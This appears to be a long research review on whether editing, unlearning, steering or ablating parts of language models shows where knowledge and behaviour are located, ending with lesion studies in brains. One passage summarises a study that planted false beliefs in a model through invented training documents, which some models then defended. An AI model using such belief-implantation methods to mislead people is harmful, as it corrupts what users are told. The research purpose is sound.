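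Facts were hard to edit when different wordings of them were linked to different neurons. When Chen and colleagues erased the neurons for one wording of such a fact, the effect on other wordings scored only 0.04 out of 1, compared with 0.30 for facts with consistent neurons. Erasing the neurons for all wordings raised the score to 0.40 but also did wider damage. The score for leaving unrelated questions alone fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, roughly doubled. Chen and colleagues suggest that neurons correspond to questions more than to facts, and that attention selects which neurons to use.

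### Removing knowledge

Knowing where a model stores a fact might matter more for deleting the fact than for overwriting it, because an overwrite only has to produce a new answer, while a deletion has to leave nothing recoverable. Unlearning means trying to remove chosen knowledge, such as private data, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Localised unlearning first looks for the weights that store the knowledge and then changes only those, with the aim of leaving everything else intact.

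In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared three methods of choosing those weights with choosing the same number at random. They used two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a dataset of questions about fictitious authors. Random choice gave the best balance between forgetting a tenth of the questions and keeping the rest. Its lead over the next best method was tiny in the Llama model (0.529 against 0.525) but clearer in the OLMo model (0.582 against 0.542).

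This could simply mean that the methods had identified the wrong weights. To rule that out, the team controlled where the knowledge was stored. They first trained a model on the questions to keep, then taught it the questions to forget while updating only a random 10% of its MLP value vectors (the rows of the second matrix), so they knew exactly which weights had learned the answers. They ran four unlearning methods on those weights and, for comparison, on a different random 10%. Targeting the correct weights brought no reliable benefit, and every p-value was above 0.3. One method on the Llama model scored 0.619 with the correct weights and 0.625 with the wrong ones. Apparently, changing one set of weights can compensate for knowledge stored in another.

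Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion by dividing factual recall into two stages. Some MLP layers look up an athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream, and later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Because causal tracing and similar methods measure effects on the output, Guo and colleagues expected these methods to favour the extraction components. They found the lookup layers by training probes at every layer and noting where the sport suddenly became easier to read. They then fine-tuned only those layers, in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, to make the models associate some athletes with a different sport.

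The difference showed up when they switched to multiple-choice questions. Edits to the lookup layers then produced the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than edits to any other location they tried. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes to see whether the other half's sports would come back. The models recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten sports after edits guided by causal tracing, against about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes showed that the early layers still held almost all the original sports after the tracing-guided edits, which likely explains the higher recovery.

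The advantage depended on the task. When Guo and colleagues edited the model to say that every player of one sport played golf, most choices of location worked about equally well. Their results on causal tracing also agree with those of Hase and colleagues, since edits at the locations it identified often did no better than updating the whole model.

Their results conflict less with Lee and colleagues' than they first appear to. Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge in weights scattered at random across the whole model and chose the comparison weights in the same way. Both sets therefore included weights from early and late layers, so the experiment could not show whether one stage of recall is a better target than another. It does show that a weight is not necessarily the right one to change just because the fact was learned there.

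A third experiment supports precise targeting, though with a weaker comparison. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted invented people's personal details in known weights of two OLMo models, of 1 and 7 billion parameters, and tested whether existing unlearning methods change those weights more than others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best existing method scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model. A simple method given the location of those weights scored 0.915. It also removed the planted details well and preserved other knowledge, and the model leaked the fewest email addresses when trained on other people's details and questioned again.

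Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting makes unlearning more robust. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention but did not retrain their models to see whether the forgotten information returned, so both results could be right. The method with access to the locations also used a different training objective from the other methods, which makes it harder to attribute the robustness to location alone. For phone and driver's licence numbers, the best ordinary method resisted the attack equally well even though it barely targeted the planted weights, so precise targeting isn't always necessary.

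Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, also argue against judging deletion only by a model's answers, and for inspecting its parameters as well. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of that research, existing methods mainly change how a model retrieves knowledge and leave the vectors that store it in place. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues (2025), however, report in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* that a better way of choosing critical parameters improves the balance between forgetting and accuracy.

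### Shared and moving parts

Anyone planning to delete a fact from a model would want to know what else uses the same part, and even a correct location reveals little about that. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, studied this overlap, which they call entanglement. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia, using a procedure that separated biology from other subjects to different degrees, and then made each model forget biology with the same three methods. Under two of the methods, the models with the clearest separation lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the most entangled model at the same level of forgetting. Under the third, the difference was only a factor of 1.3, which was within the margin of error. The training procedure may have changed other things about the models, but the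 experiment is fairly direct evidence that the damage to other knowledge depends on what shares the target's structure.

The parts of a model that perform a task can also shift while someone is editing them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, during fine-tuning. They measured the shift by adding up how much each connection's causal effect changed. Circuits shifted substantially even on tasks the models had already mastered, and attention components shifted much more than MLPs. Restricting an update to the parts that matter at the start may therefore freeze parts that the model would have used by the end. The team suspects that localised editing looks better than it is because researchers usually test it on facts, which depend heavily on the more stable MLPs. If so, success in editing facts is weak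 evidence that the same approach will work for skills.

### What an edit changes beyond its prompt

An edit should first be checked in normal use. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that the usual tests make success too easy. They give the model the correct answer's earlier tokens while it produces the later ones, so an early mistake can't affect the rest of the answer. They also cut the output to the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors the model would have made after that point. Yang and colleagues instead let models generate text freely and stop on their own, and had another language model judge the answers. The table gives the share of successful edits on questions that each model had previously got wrong.

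| Model | Method | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Fine-tuning | 100% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3-8b | ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3-8b | MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3-8b | Fine-tuning | 100% | 56.0% |

ROME beat fine-tuning on the newer model but not on the older one. Some other methods did far worse, and six methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2. Paraphrasing the question lowered ROME's success on Llama-2 to 41.1%.

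Checking neighbouring facts tests whether an edit is specific, and the choice of neighbours matters a great deal. Meng and colleagues point out that unrelated facts picked at random reveal little damage, because an edit is most likely to spill over onto similar subjects. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, a question about another Seattle landmark would be more informative than one about the author of a novel. Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects on unrelated questions after a single edit. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, edits outside the lookup layers spilled over onto similar facts slightly more often.

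Editing a fact should also change some other answers. If the Space Needle is in Paris, then it is in France, and a visitor would pay for the lift in euros. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects and often test them with multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine the edited fact with another one. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), ROME edits to GPT-2 XL succeeded on 61.5% of direct questions but only 12.5% of multi-hop ones. The paper calls these "orphaned facts", which the model can recall but not reason with. The gap between direct and multi-hop success fell from 49 percentage points to about 25 with a method that edits a whole circuit, so that the new fact also reaches the components that use it.

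The choice of layer may matter more for two-step questions than for direct recall. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) attributes some failures to "hopping too late". If the model only retrieves "Paris" in a late layer, it has too few layers left to get from Paris to France. Writing the same fact into several layers raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, nearly doubling it to about 32%. Hase and colleagues found that editing almost any layer with ROME could make a model say "Paris", but their scores did not measure what the model could then do with the answer.

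Deletion has ripple effects too. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FaithUn*, use "superficial unlearning" for methods that fail to remove connected knowledge that should go, or that erase unrelated knowledge. Newer editing methods do not yet reliably handle the consequences of an edit either. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reviews recent attempts to improve ROME-type methods on complex tasks and describes their performance as still unsatisfactory. Edited models are known to rely too heavily on the subject, so they tend to give the new answer to other questions about it.

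Edits also interfere with one another. A company that corrected its model's mistakes as it found them would make many edits in sequence. When Yang, Sun and colleagues simulated this, the average success rate fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits. Showing that each edit is safe alone therefore doesn't justify deploying a thousand of them in sequence.

### Editing compared with training on documents

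Whether a developer should edit a model at all depends on what else would work. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a false belief, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The first was a persuasive prompt. The second was AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT that is designed to confine its changes to directions that existing knowledge does not use. The third, which required no localisation, was fine-tuning the model on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the claim, mixed with ordinary web text.

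They then checked whether the model acted on the belief, for instance when writing code for a smart oven, and whether it kept the belief under pressure. AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without changing the rest of what the model said about the subject. Prompted models used the false temperature in their work but tended to give it up when challenged. The models trained on documents usually used it and kept it when challenged, and some defended it with details from the invented material.

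The comparison put AlphaEdit at some disadvantage because it makes single-sentence edits, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each detailed story they wanted to implant into separate claims. Document training also had trouble with claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated it.

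## What a successful edit proves about location

Researchers also argue in the opposite direction. They edit part of a model, see the behaviour change as predicted, and conclude that the behaviour is located in that part. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe this as a template that many interpretability studies follow. Written out, the argument is:

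1. If the behaviour is located here, an edit here will change it as predicted.
2. If the behaviour is not located here, an edit here will not change it as predicted.
3. An edit here changed it as predicted.
4. So the behaviour is located here.

The conclusion depends on premise 2, and premise 2 is the one that fails. Hase and colleagues had already found that ROME can change a fact at layers where causal tracing gives little sign of it. A weaker version of the premise, that edits in the wrong place seldom work, would still make a successful edit count for something. How much it counts for is a ratio:

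odds after the edit = odds before × P(edit works, if located here) / P(edit works, if not located here)

If edits succeed as often at the wrong locations as at the right ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a successful edit is no evidence that its location is right. We therefore need to know how often edits succeed at arbitrarily chosen locations.

### Truthfulness in 16 attention heads

Wang and Veitch measured this by repeating an experiment called inference-time intervention. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers). They tried to make it more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

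To find candidate heads, the researchers ran the model on questions paired with truthful and false answers, trained a probe on each head to tell the two kinds apart, and kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model wrote its own answers, they steered each head using the difference between its average activity on truthful answers and on false ones. They scored the answers on truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, since a model can avoid every falsehood by declining to answer.

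For comparison, they did the same with 16 random heads, 16 times. The probe-chosen heads scored much higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like strong evidence that the probe-chosen heads are special.

However, the comparison built each head's edit in the same way, and that method favours heads with good probes because the probes and the steering directions come from the same recorded activity. If a head's activity barely separates truthful from false answers, the difference between its averages for the two is mostly noise, so adding that difference to the head's output does little to make answers more truthful. Editing a random head could therefore fail because the head has nothing to do with truthfulness, or because the method produced a bad edit.

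### The best edit for each set of heads

To tell these explanations apart, Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit that each set of heads allows. They rearranged the data into pairs of a truthful and a false answer to the same question, and trained the edit with IPO, a method for teaching a model to prefer one answer over another. For each pair, it calculates how far the edit has shifted the model towards the truthful answer:

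gap = log[P(truthful) after / P(truthful) before] − log[P(false) after / P(false) before]

Training then minimises (gap − 1/(2τ))², where τ is a setting varied from 0.1 to 0.5. At τ = 0.5 the target gap is 1, so the edit should make the truthful answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the false one. Overshooting the target raises the loss as much as undershooting it, which helps keep the edit from harming other qualities of the answers.

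The edit is a rank-one change to the matrix that carries the heads' outputs into the residual stream. In each layer it has this effect:

addition to the residual stream = (a · o) × (sum of W_h b_h over the chosen heads)

Here o is the list of all the head outputs in the layer, and W_h is the part of the matrix that belongs to head h. Training finds a and b. The vector b_h acts as the steering direction for head h, and a · o sets its strength for each input. Wang and Veitch confined the edit to certain heads by fixing b_h at zero for all the others.

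With no restriction on heads, the trained edit achieved an almost perfect balance of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than the original intervention. It did about as well when confined to the 16 probe-chosen heads, but it often did just as well when confined to the same random heads on which the original intervention had done so badly. Its success at the probe-chosen heads therefore seems to be weaker evidence for the localisation than it would be on its own.

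Editing 16 heads at once might be flexible enough to produce any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch trained a separate edit on each of 24 randomly chosen heads. Five of these edits worked as well as the unrestricted edit, and probes were not accurate on any of those five heads.

By the ratio above, a success at that rate is weak evidence of location. Suppose truthfulness sat in exactly one of the 1,024 heads, an edit there was certain to work, and edits at other heads worked 5 times in 24. A successful edit would then multiply the odds that the edited head is the right one by 4.8, from 1:1,023 to about 1:213. For sets of 16 heads, where random sets do about as well as the chosen ones, the multiplier is close to 1.

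The single-head edits were not fully confined to one head. Only b was restricted, while a still took input from every head in the layer, so the edit could use information from the other 31 heads. The experiment also covers only one fairly old model and one behaviour. Still, one clear case is enough to show that a successful edit cannot establish a location by itself.

The probe-chosen heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the score depends on the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers rather than on what it writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes, but they don't consider this rigorous evidence either.

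The claim that a behaviour is "located" in some part of a model can be weak or strong. A successful edit proves only the weak claim, that editing that part can change the behaviour. Someone who wants to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few attention heads needs the stronger claim that those heads are unique or at least necessary. Otherwise, the model's truthfulness could change because of activity in heads that nobody is watching.

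Researchers still compare locations using a single intervention method. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), steering the chosen activations of Gemma2-9B-it gave an average accuracy of 83.96% on commonsense and mathematics questions, against 79.08% for activations picked at random. This is a good reason to steer the chosen activations when using that method, but a much weaker reason to think that the model's reasoning happens there, because a different method might suit the random activations better.

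### A patch through a dormant path

An edit can also succeed by opening a path that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for subspace patching, which copies activity from one run into another only along chosen directions. Researchers often find these directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains them so that the patch produces the wanted output.

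Their example is a network that copies a number x from input to output. It has three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x, and the output is 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is dormant, because it stays at 0 whatever the input. Only unit 3 carries x to the output. The table shows the results of running the network on 1 and patching in activity from a run on 5.

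| What we patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The diagonal between units 1 and 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The diagonal is the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. A state's position along it is the sum of units 1 and 2 divided by √2, which is 1/√2 in the run on 1 and 5/√2 in the run on 5. To make up the difference, the patch adds 2 to each unit. This raises unit 2 to 2, a value no input could produce, and its weight of 2 adds 4 to the output. The patch has the same effect on the output as the patch to unit 3, yet it leaves unit 3 unchanged. The two runs differ along the diagonal because of unit 1, which is disconnected from the output, and the patch changes the output through unit 2, which is otherwise dormant.

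Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John give milk to someone, the model completes it with "Mary", and earlier research had traced how. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seems to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the signal in that MLP and another in the residual stream. They patched along each direction, then removed its causally disconnected part and patched again. In the table, a shift of 100% eliminates the model's average preference for the right name, and a larger shift reverses it.

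| What they patched | Shift towards the wrong name | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's activity | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of it. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and the residual-stream direction is faithful to what the model does. The MLP might instead contain two signals that normally cancel out, but they consider this less likely, partly because they could find such a direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Such directions are easy to find because the MLP's second matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so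 at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activity have no effect on its output.

They also connected this to fact editing. In GPT-2 XL, they approximated ROME's edits with interventions on a single direction, and the two were very similar in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part of those directions, the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. This could explain why ROME works at layers that don't seem to store the fact. It doesn't count against ROME as an editing method, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but an edit's success doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

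### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects directions that are plainly correct. Unit 3 of the small network is an example. Part of its direction is disconnected too, because raising unit 3 by 2 and lowering unit 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When Wu and colleagues removed that part and patched from 5 into 1 again, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remained.

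That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. If that direction is rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, the output is 5, but what remains of the diagonal also gives 5 when rescaled. Both directions therefore fail the test or both pass, depending on the scaling, so the test cannot distinguish the real path from the dormant one. A network with a single output is an extreme case, because only one direction in its hidden units affects the output. In GPT-2, the test at least gave different results for the MLP and the residual stream.

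Wu and colleagues argue more generally that there is no reason to expect a model's natural activity to avoid the disconnected dimensions, so a direction that describes this activity well will usually be partly disconnected. They see the supposed illusions as facts about the geometry of the model's representations. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their small network are somewhat arbitrary, since the diagonal looks like the real path if we describe the hidden units in a rotated coordinate system. But they reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would mix activity from attention heads and MLPs, which do different kinds of work.

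In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect in GPT-2. A shift of 46.7% flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they read as a failure to find anything. Moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a shift of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that supplies half the necessary shift matters even if it can't change the answer alone. The criticism is harder to answer for factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only return the answer from the other run, and would probably not work for any other fact.

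Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the name task themselves and got nearly the same results, flipping 70% of predictions in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They agree that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions. The disagreement is therefore less about GPT-2 than about what to call an intervention that works through a dormant path. I think the label matters less to anyone inferring a location from an edit than the fact that such an intervention can look successful.

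### States a model never reaches by itself

Unit 2 of the small network had an effect only because the patch moved it to a value that no input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is common. Suppose that a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but a patch that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. The paper proves that some combination of this kind leaves the natural range for almost any shape, the exception being a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

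They then tested three common methods: adding an average difference, replacing activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of DAS. All three produced states that differed from the model's natural states more than natural states differ from each other.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model to put verbs in the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. They also compared each model's activity on a prompt with scrambled examples of the task and on a prompt with correct examples. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical difference in activity between the two prompts. When shortened to the length of that difference, they had almost no effect. Copying in the model's own activity from the correct prompt at the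 steered layer alone also did little, producing less than 2% of the effect of copying it at that layer and every later one. At least in these two cases, the steering did not work by recreating the state the model normally uses at that layer.

According to Grant and colleagues, an unnatural state is harmless to a claim about what a layer does if it differs from a natural state only in dimensions that the layer ignores. It may also be harmless if the edit changes the size of a value and later layers use only its sign. But this depends on the claim, because a difference that cancels out in a layer's total output can still mislead someone studying the individual weights inside that layer.

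The harmful cases involve "hidden pathways". In one example, a small network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and adding the average difference between the classes makes it label B inputs as A. For one of the two kinds of B input, the new label depends entirely on a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs from both classes. The output confirms the researchers' hypothesis, but through a mechanism the network never uses on natural inputs.

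Such an edit can also do damage that appears only later. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a signal from the context that can trigger a third answer, C. The signal must normally reach 1 to do so, but after the edit 0.75 is enough. Anyone who tested the edit only with signals below 0.75 would consider it safe. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an edit moves the model's activity outside the ignored dimensions and checking its effects in varied contexts.

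Grant and colleagues also propose a way to keep edits closer to natural states. While DAS learns which directions to patch, an extra penalty pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states in which the relevant variables have the same values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the patches less accurate. In a small artificial task, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions transferred better to classes not used in training. Reducing divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, and they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

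### What would make an edit good evidence

A successful edit counts as evidence of a location only if researchers show that comparable edits elsewhere fail. The simplest comparison is with an equal number of random locations of the same kind. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a Qwen model trained on an overseer's corrections did nearly as well when training was confined to eight located layers (3.3 million trainable parameters) as when it was unrestricted (15 million). That is a useful saving, but the study didn't test eight other layers, which might have done equally well. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* used a better design, with control layers and random directions. It also registered its predictions, each with a numerical threshold, before testing them on held-out problems. The predictions covered failures as well as successes, including one model's failure to respond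 to steering.

A random direction used as a control can itself change the behaviour being measured. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of steering the events in generated stories, a random direction lowered the measure for social events by 6.6 percentage points. The steering direction raised the measure by 23.7 points compared with the random one, so the main finding held, but a comparison with no steering would have mixed the two effects. A random direction can also be too weak a control. Shih and colleagues tested several other directions scaled to the same length as their steering vector. In Llama, only the intended vector worked. In Qwen, it produced 54% of the reference effect, compared with 18% for a random direction, but three directions built from task activity, including one for a different task, did better, at 61% to 67%.

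Wang and Veitch's experiment shows why a claim that one location is special to a behaviour should be tested against the best edit at each rival location. This takes more work, because it means training a new edit for every rival. Someone who only wants to know where a particular steering method works best can use that same method at every location.

Even then, a successful edit at one location may not identify what the model represents there. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if later layers ignore some direction, adding it to a steering vector doesn't affect the output, at least for small changes, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. They tested this on two models and five traits, such as formality and politeness, and found that adding random perpendicular directions to a steering vector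 made a negligible difference on average. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. One pair pointed in nearly opposite directions and still gave similar scores, though this would also happen if neither vector had much effect on the trait.

Researchers can learn more from an edit by predicting how the model will use the edited value, as well as its final answer. Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal value for this bit without changing the written text. If the model computes from that value, it should apply the next move to the altered state.

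The model did so 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the result changed to match. They also copied in the altered state from another sequence, where a different result had followed it. Under the first set of rules, the model then computed the result of its own next move 80% of the time and repeated the other sequence's result only 20%. An edit that merely pushed the model towards a particular answer would not have these effects.

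On the same task, a steering vector produced the target state on 64% of new examples, which is not much lower. However, at most 13% of its strength lay in the directions that held the hidden bit, so a very different change achieved similar success. The test was possible because Shih and colleagues chose the rules and trained the model to write down its states. For truthfulness, nobody has an equally exact account of what the model should compute next, so it is much harder to make a prediction that only an edit in the right location would satisfy.

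## What removing parts shows in brains, chips and networks

Researchers can edit part of a model to learn what a new value there can do, or ablate it to learn how the model behaves without it. Neuroscientists have relied on the second kind of evidence for more than a century, because injuries, strokes and surgery destroy parts of the brain, and people often lose particular abilities as a result. Doctors also use maps of such lasting damage, called lesions, to choose where to treat patients.

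### Single and double dissociation

In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber set out the lesion evidence needed to tie an ability to a place in the brain. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, points out that this doesn't show whether other areas are also involved in that ability, or whether the temporal lobes also do other things.

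Teuber took both seriously because of Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark only after injury to one visual area. They lost the habit of running a maze after injury to that area or any other of equal size. Someone who had damaged only the visual area would have concluded that it was specifically responsible for both habits. Lashley's comparison with equally large lesions elsewhere serves the same purpose as ablating random components in a network.

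A single dissociation is a lesion that impairs one ability and spares another. It is weak evidence that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain, because one task may just be harder. Lashley's rats struggled with a complex maze after losing more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was, but could still run a simpler one after losing up to 50%. A 30% lesion would therefore impair rats on the complex maze but not the simpler one, even though both tasks depend on the whole cortex.

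Teuber's answer was the double dissociation. One patient has a lesion in one place and fails only at task 2, while another has a lesion somewhere else and fails only at task 1, so neither task can be harder for everybody. The patients HM and KF are a well-known example. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. KF, who had damage to the left parietal lobe, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Psychologists at the time thought that everything in long-term memory had to pass through short-term memory, and KF's case was strong evidence that it does not.

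Teuber called double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof", which was too strong. Suppose that both tasks draw on a single resource. Task 1 copes well with moderate damage and then collapses, while performance on task 2 falls steadily. With some invented scores, two patients might look like this:

| Patient | Resource lost | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 95% | 70% |
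| B | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Patient A can do better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B better on task 2 than on task 1, even when both tasks rely on a single resource and B has lost more of it. Davies credits the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice with the remedy, which is to also compare the patients with each other on each task. A must beat B on task 1, and B must beat A on task 2. Damage to a single resource can't produce that result, because more damage never improves performance.

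Even a proper crossover has explanations other than separate systems. In another of Shallice's examples, one patient has a blind spot 15 degrees from the centre of vision and another has one at 9 degrees. Each sees perfectly where the other is blind, because the lesions are in different places that do the same kind of work, not in separate systems for seeing at 9 and 15 degrees. Davies concludes that a double dissociation, like any other evidence, supports a theory of separate systems if that theory explains it better than its rivals do.

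### Lesions in connected systems

The usual reasoning from lesions also assumes that the undamaged parts keep working as before. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, tested what happens when they don't. They simulated damage to parts of the network that links the cortex with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and looked at where activity fell. When they applied the standard forms of inference to this pattern, every one, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures.

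In some experiments on real brains, animals that had stopped orienting, or turning towards a stimulus, after one lesion started doing so again after further damage. If a second lesion can restore a behaviour, the area destroyed by the first can't have been its only source. In an earlier paper, Young and colleagues reproduced such effects in models and used them to explain why single and double dissociations are unreliable.

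With a more formal method, Young and colleagues could still use lesion effects to work out which structures contributed to which functions in a simple network that reproduced normal, lost and restored orienting. The method required knowing how the structures were connected, though they add that this knowledge is not enough by itself. Brain researchers seldom know all the connections, whereas anyone with a language model's weights does.

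Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, challenged the inference in a different way, using an artificial neural network that read words. *Commentary on Thomas* describes how it worked. The network turned a word's spelling into its meaning through feed-forward connections, which carry activity in one direction, and recurrent connections, which send it round again. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore impaired the reading of abstract words more, while damage to the recurrent connections impaired the reading of concrete words more. By the usual reasoning, the network should have had one module for abstract words and another for concrete words, but it had neither.

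Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that Plaut's result reflects a different use of terms more than a different conclusion. When Bullinaria damaged networks in which every unit contributes to every task, regular items nearly always outlasted irregular ones, which is only a single dissociation. Earlier double dissociations in such networks came largely from their small size, since a single neuron in a tiny network can act as a module. But Bullinaria also describes a case where general damage can produce a double dissociation, between common irregular words and rare regular ones, and failing to find other such cases is less conclusive than finding one.

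The dispute over the word "module" matters less to anyone planning an intervention. The lesions revealed a real difference in how important Plaut's two sets of connections were to abstract and concrete words, but the difference was only relative. Cutting the feed-forward connections to remove abstract words would also damage concrete words.

Double dissociations can also arise by chance. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and argued that these were just the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage enough copies of a network at random, a few will lose far more of one ability than of another, and a few will show the reverse. Researchers therefore need to report the whole distribution of results, because the most striking pair alone would hide the role of chance.

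### A song that survives the loss of a region

Many neuroscientists now prefer to silence a brain region temporarily, because the brain then has no time to adapt and hide what the region did. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) showed that this can cause the opposite error, making a region seem necessary for a skill that survives without it. They briefly silenced areas that animals were known to be able to lose permanently while keeping two particular skills.

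In the first experiment, rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats keep this skill after their motor cortex is destroyed. But when the team injected muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, their performance dropped sharply, even though the drug reached a far smaller volume than the lesions had. The team later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats and found its skill intact ten days afterwards. Stimulating the area with light for as little as 50 milliseconds also disrupted the presses.

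The songbird experiment explains more because researchers understand the circuit for song much better. In zebra finches, a brain area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. Five birds sang normally when they resumed singing two days after the team destroyed Nif on both sides. Five others sang within about 20 minutes of receiving muscimol in Nif, but their song had broken down into something like the babble of a young bird, and it also resembled the song of birds without an HVC. The same dose had no effect when injected above Nif, closer to HVC, so the disruption did not come from the drug leaking into HVC.

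To see what happened in between, the team tried to destroy Nif on one side in 11 birds with an electric current while recording from HVC on that side. They destroyed more than 80% of the area in four. HVC's resting activity collapsed at once and recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded. By the second day the birds sang as before, and by the third HVC's activity pattern during song differed from the original by no more than normal drift in the recordings. HVC's activity changed more when the current destroyed more of Nif.

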